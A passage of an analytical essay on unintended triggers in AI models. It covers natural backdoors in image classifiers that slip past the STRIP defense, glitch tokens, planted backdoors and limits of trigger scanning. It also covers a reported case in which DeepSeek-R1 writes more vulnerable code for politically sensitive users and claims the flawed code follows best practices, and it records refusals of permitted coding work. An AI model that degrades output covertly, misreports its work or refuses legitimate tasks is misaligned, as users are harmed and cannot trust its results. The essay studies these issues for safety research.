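The total of 315 depends on a generous definition. One type of trigger replaces half of the image with half of another picture, and on 20 small image models it succeeded 99.95 percent of the time on average. A person might well hesitate over such a picture too. Triggers that slightly warp the image succeeded only 31.5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among ten classes. A program also had to search for all these triggers, so the count doesn't measure how often someone would find one by accident.

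There is fairly good evidence that the models learned these weaknesses from their data. The researchers built triggers that worked on three models, then tried them on five others with different designs but the same training data. Most still worked more than 70 percent of the time, although one type changed the output for only about half of the images in three of the models. Glitch tokens are different, since unrelated base models tended to replace " SolidGoldMagikarp" with different words.

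Natural triggers also got past defenses designed for planted ones. One defense, STRIP, lays other images over a suspicious one and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer, which models tend to do when the image contains a planted trigger. In 17 of 20 models, STRIP let through at least 20 percent of the images altered with natural patches. Tao and colleagues think this is because a natural trigger is made of features that the model also uses for normal images, so it doesn't stand out.

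Retraining a model on newly generated patches worked better. In one model, it cut the success rate of patch triggers from 95 to 27 percent, while normal accuracy fell from 93 to 91 percent. But triggers made from half of another picture still worked every time.

These results partly answer the objection, because ordinary training does produce learned triggers that nobody intended. But a classifier can only choose a class, so its triggers reveal very little about what a model that writes text or runs programs would do.

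### Incoherent answers and competent action

Most responses to glitch tokens are useless text, such as broken-off answers and garbled punctuation. To do serious harm after reading a trigger, a model would have to act competently, perhaps over many steps, and an answer like "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" shows no such competence.

One can reply that a model keeps its abilities when it gets an odd input. To cause harm, the input only has to change what the model uses them for. ChatGPT's answer about Chesterton and the wealth of industrial civilization made sense once one read the glitch token as "distribute". Claude Opus 5 wrote technical specifications and short stories in response to three hyphens. Some harm also takes little skill. A model might leave a security check out of its code, and a programmer who relies on that code may not notice.

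This reply shows that unplanted responses can be coherent, but not that they can also be aimed at something harmful. Each of Opus 5's documents continued in the direction its earlier text suggested, and when the model spoke as Claude in them, it generally refused dangerous requests. A reported finding about DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, would be much closer to the behavior people worry about, if it is real.

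### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The finding comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and changed only the system prompt. They started with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added a type of customer, such as a cybersecurity company, and a political reference, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". None of these additions was relevant to the task.

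The researchers tested 121 versions of the system prompt on every task, five times each, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. A second language model rated each answer's security from 1 to 5. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human reviewer 91 percent of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. The researchers ran the open weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't have affected the results.

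With nothing added to the prompt, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent. That is a 43 percent increase, though CrowdStrike described it as almost 50 percent. It also reported significant effects for mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often had even stronger biases.

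In one longer example, the model wrote invalid PHP payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, with passwords built into it, and told the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In another, it built a working app for a Uyghur community website, but anyone could access the administration page. Every repetition of that test produced severe flaws, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

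In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected that the researchers had picked their worst case. They gave an exact rate for Tibet combined with an industrial control system, but not for Taiwan, for Hong Kong or for Tibet alone.

A rough calculation supports his suspicion. Each system prompt produced 250 answers, five for each of 50 tasks, so 27.2 percent is 68 answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline. If the answers were independent and the additions had no effect, a rise this large would occur in about one comparison in 70. With 120 altered prompts, one or two should show such a rise by chance. The reported effects for Falun Gong and the Uyghurs may be based on more data, since each phrase could appear in several prompts, but nobody can check this without the rates.

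### A failed replication

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four attempts to reproduce the effect:

- The first followed the original method with two of the political triggers and a control, on 20 tasks with five answers each. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5.
- The second used the same answers but asked the judge a yes-or-no question about a particular flaw in each task.
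- The third tested general programming ability instead of security. The model solved the problems normally even when the prompt became much more hostile to the Chinese government. It started to refuse only when the prompt also called Falun Gong a terrorist group.
- The fourth used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public security test that checks code with a fixed program instead of a language model.

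None of them found a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

This is weaker evidence against the effect than it looks. If the true rates are 19 and 27.2 percent, a test with 100 answers per condition, as in the first attempt, would find a significant difference only about 28 percent of the time. With 282 answers per condition, it would find one about 64 percent of the time. Finding one 80 percent of the time would take about 410 independent answers per condition.

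The first attempt also had an unusually high baseline. The judge rated 85 percent of answers as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A commenter first blamed the tasks or the judge for the high rate, then read some of the answers and agreed that the code was insecure. gersonkroiz warned that the team had no background in security and that the original post left out many details of the method.

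The baseline vulnerability rate varies widely between studies. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) measured a rate of 1.8 percent for DeepSeek R1 using two automatic code checkers. Such checkers miss a lot, and human reviewers found real vulnerabilities in 24 of 90 programs from categories where the checkers had flagged nothing. Studies of nominally the same model have reported rates of 1.8, 19 and 85 percent, so the choice of tasks and judge evidently affects the rate far more than the political words do.

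### What could explain the effect

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Its researchers suggested the cause was a form of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on something narrow makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training to meet that requirement might have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and those associations could have made its code worse. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

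Several other explanations are possible. One is that the words "industrial control system" might by themselves lead to different code, whatever the country. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found no significant effect of industry wording across eight sectors, including energy and nuclear power, which makes this less likely. But their result pools six models, and DeepSeek R1 contributed little to it because it produced code for only 43 percent of the prompts. They also didn't test any of the political words.

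The model may instead react to groups it has learned to associate with danger, whether or not they are sensitive in China. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a news story about CrowdStrike's tests, reports that code for a system run by Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as normal. Islamic State is unpopular with most governments, so a bias toward the Chinese government can't be the whole explanation. A half-suppressed refusal, in which the model starts to hold back but still writes code, might have the same effect.

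The judge could also be the cause. If it was given the system prompt, it may have rated the same code more strictly when it was meant for an industrial control system. A good replication would hide the prompt from the judge, publish the rate for every version and include places that are equally unusual but politically harmless, such as Bhutan.

The evidence for refusals is much better than for insecure code. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of DeepSeek-R1's refusals, the visible reasoning contained a full plan for the task, but the answer was a one-line refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model explicitly refused 90.3 percent of English test requests about China and 11.1 percent of those about other countries.

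Such refusals can depend on the language as well as the subject. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused to discuss that subject in Chinese.

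These refusals are coherent and clearly learned, but they are a poor example of unplanted behavior because developers in China have a legal reason to train for them. Chinese also isn't a rare input. If the insecure code is real, it would be an unintended side effect of deliberate training. That is a more believable route to harmful behavior than a token missing from the training data, since the model would have learned something and then applied it where nobody expected.

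### Sorting the cases

Two questions distinguish these cases better than the label "glitch" does. Did training teach the model to respond this way to this kind of input? Does the response make sense as behavior?

| Case | Learned? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken-off or garbled answers to glitch tokens | No | No |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" read as "distribute" | Probably not | Yes, as a consistent misreading |
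| AI themes in answers about " petertodd" | Unknown | Yes |
| Errors on pairs of half characters | No | No |
| Drift after many repetitions of "poem" | In part | Fluent but off the subject |
| Attempts to print a seahorse emoji | In part | At first |
| Documents that Opus 5 wrote after "---" | In part | Yes |
| Natural triggers in classifiers | Yes | A single wrong label |
| DeepSeek-R1's refusals | Yes, probably on purpose | Yes |
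| DeepSeek-R1's less secure code | Yes, if the effect is real | Yes, if the effect is real |
| Planted backdoors | Yes, on purpose | Usually |

"In part" means that the model learned something useful in training but applied it in the wrong place. For example, Llama 2 treats a word repeated many times like the first token of a text.

No confirmed case in the table is unplanted, fully learned, coherent and harmful. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is the only candidate, and the evidence for it is one company's unpublished data. The cases that come closest to coherent behavior also involve well-trained tokens, so a more complete list of glitch tokens wouldn't help find more such cases.

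### Finding the next kind

People who know about glitch tokens can quickly find most of the severe ones, as Land and Bartolo did in OLMo. On this view, the episode is reassuring because researchers went from a puzzling anecdote to a systematic method in little more than a year.

The method works for glitch tokens only because under-training leaves marks in the embeddings. Tao and colleagues measured what happens when a search assumes the wrong kind of trigger. The best existing scanner found 65 of their natural backdoors, all of them patches, and missed the other 250. The scanners worked as designed, but most of the triggers took forms they weren't built to find.

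Such searches are even harder in language models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a multi-year backdoor research program run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The most successful method in its competitions was arguably *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from a bad response to the input that causes it. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible texts and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Working backwards also requires some idea of what the bad response is, and nobody would have thought to search for inputs that make a model say "distribute".

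The first glitch token researchers found was harmless and funny, and it led them to the rest. If the first example of another kind of trigger does damage, a good detection method developed afterward will be too late to prevent it.

A related objection is that the failures aren't surprising, because a model will handle a token badly if it hardly ever sees it in training, so they shouldn't change anyone's view of what else training might produce. One LessWrong commenter replied that this sounded like hindsight bias, and asked what else might seem bizarre beforehand but obvious afterwards.

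The record partly supports the commenter. The underlying problem was easy enough to foresee, since Sennrich and colleagues had noticed a useless vocabulary entry in 2015. But they treated it as wasted space, and nobody seems to have concluded from it that a chatbot would insult people. Even now, we can use the explanation to predict that a model will fail on an under-trained token, but not what it will say or do, which matters most for safety.

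Opus 5 is a better test because it came out more than three years after the discovery of glitch tokens. Within days, users explained its continuations by pointing to next-token prediction, which the field already understood, but there is no sign that anyone had predicted the behavior. Being able to explain a strange behavior afterward gives little assurance that people will foresee the next one.

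### Planted backdoors and hidden goals

Experiments with planted backdoors show that a network can hold a coherent and reliable response to a rare input. *Gaperon* (2025) pretrained a family of English and French models on text containing harmless triggers, each followed by a switch to another language. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, switched as intended more than 89 percent of the time, and the two larger ones more than 98 percent. Reese and colleagues add that planted triggers stay dormant in normal tests and that nobody can yet remove them with certainty. But these experiments can't show whether ordinary training would ever produce such a response, because someone supplied the examples that taught it. Glitch tokens show that ordinary training leaves unintended responses to rare inputs, but not that these can be competent. Even together, the two results don't prove that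 a competent and harmful response can arise by itself, much less that a model can have a hidden goal. A goal would have to guide the model toward the same outcome in many different situations, whereas switching languages or writing the wrong word is a single fixed reaction. Training also can't reward a response to an input that never occurs in it, so a model would have to learn a harmful aim from inputs it did see and then carry it over to the rare one. Experiments on how training in one area changes behavior in another therefore bear more directly on hidden goals than further counts of glitch tokens do.
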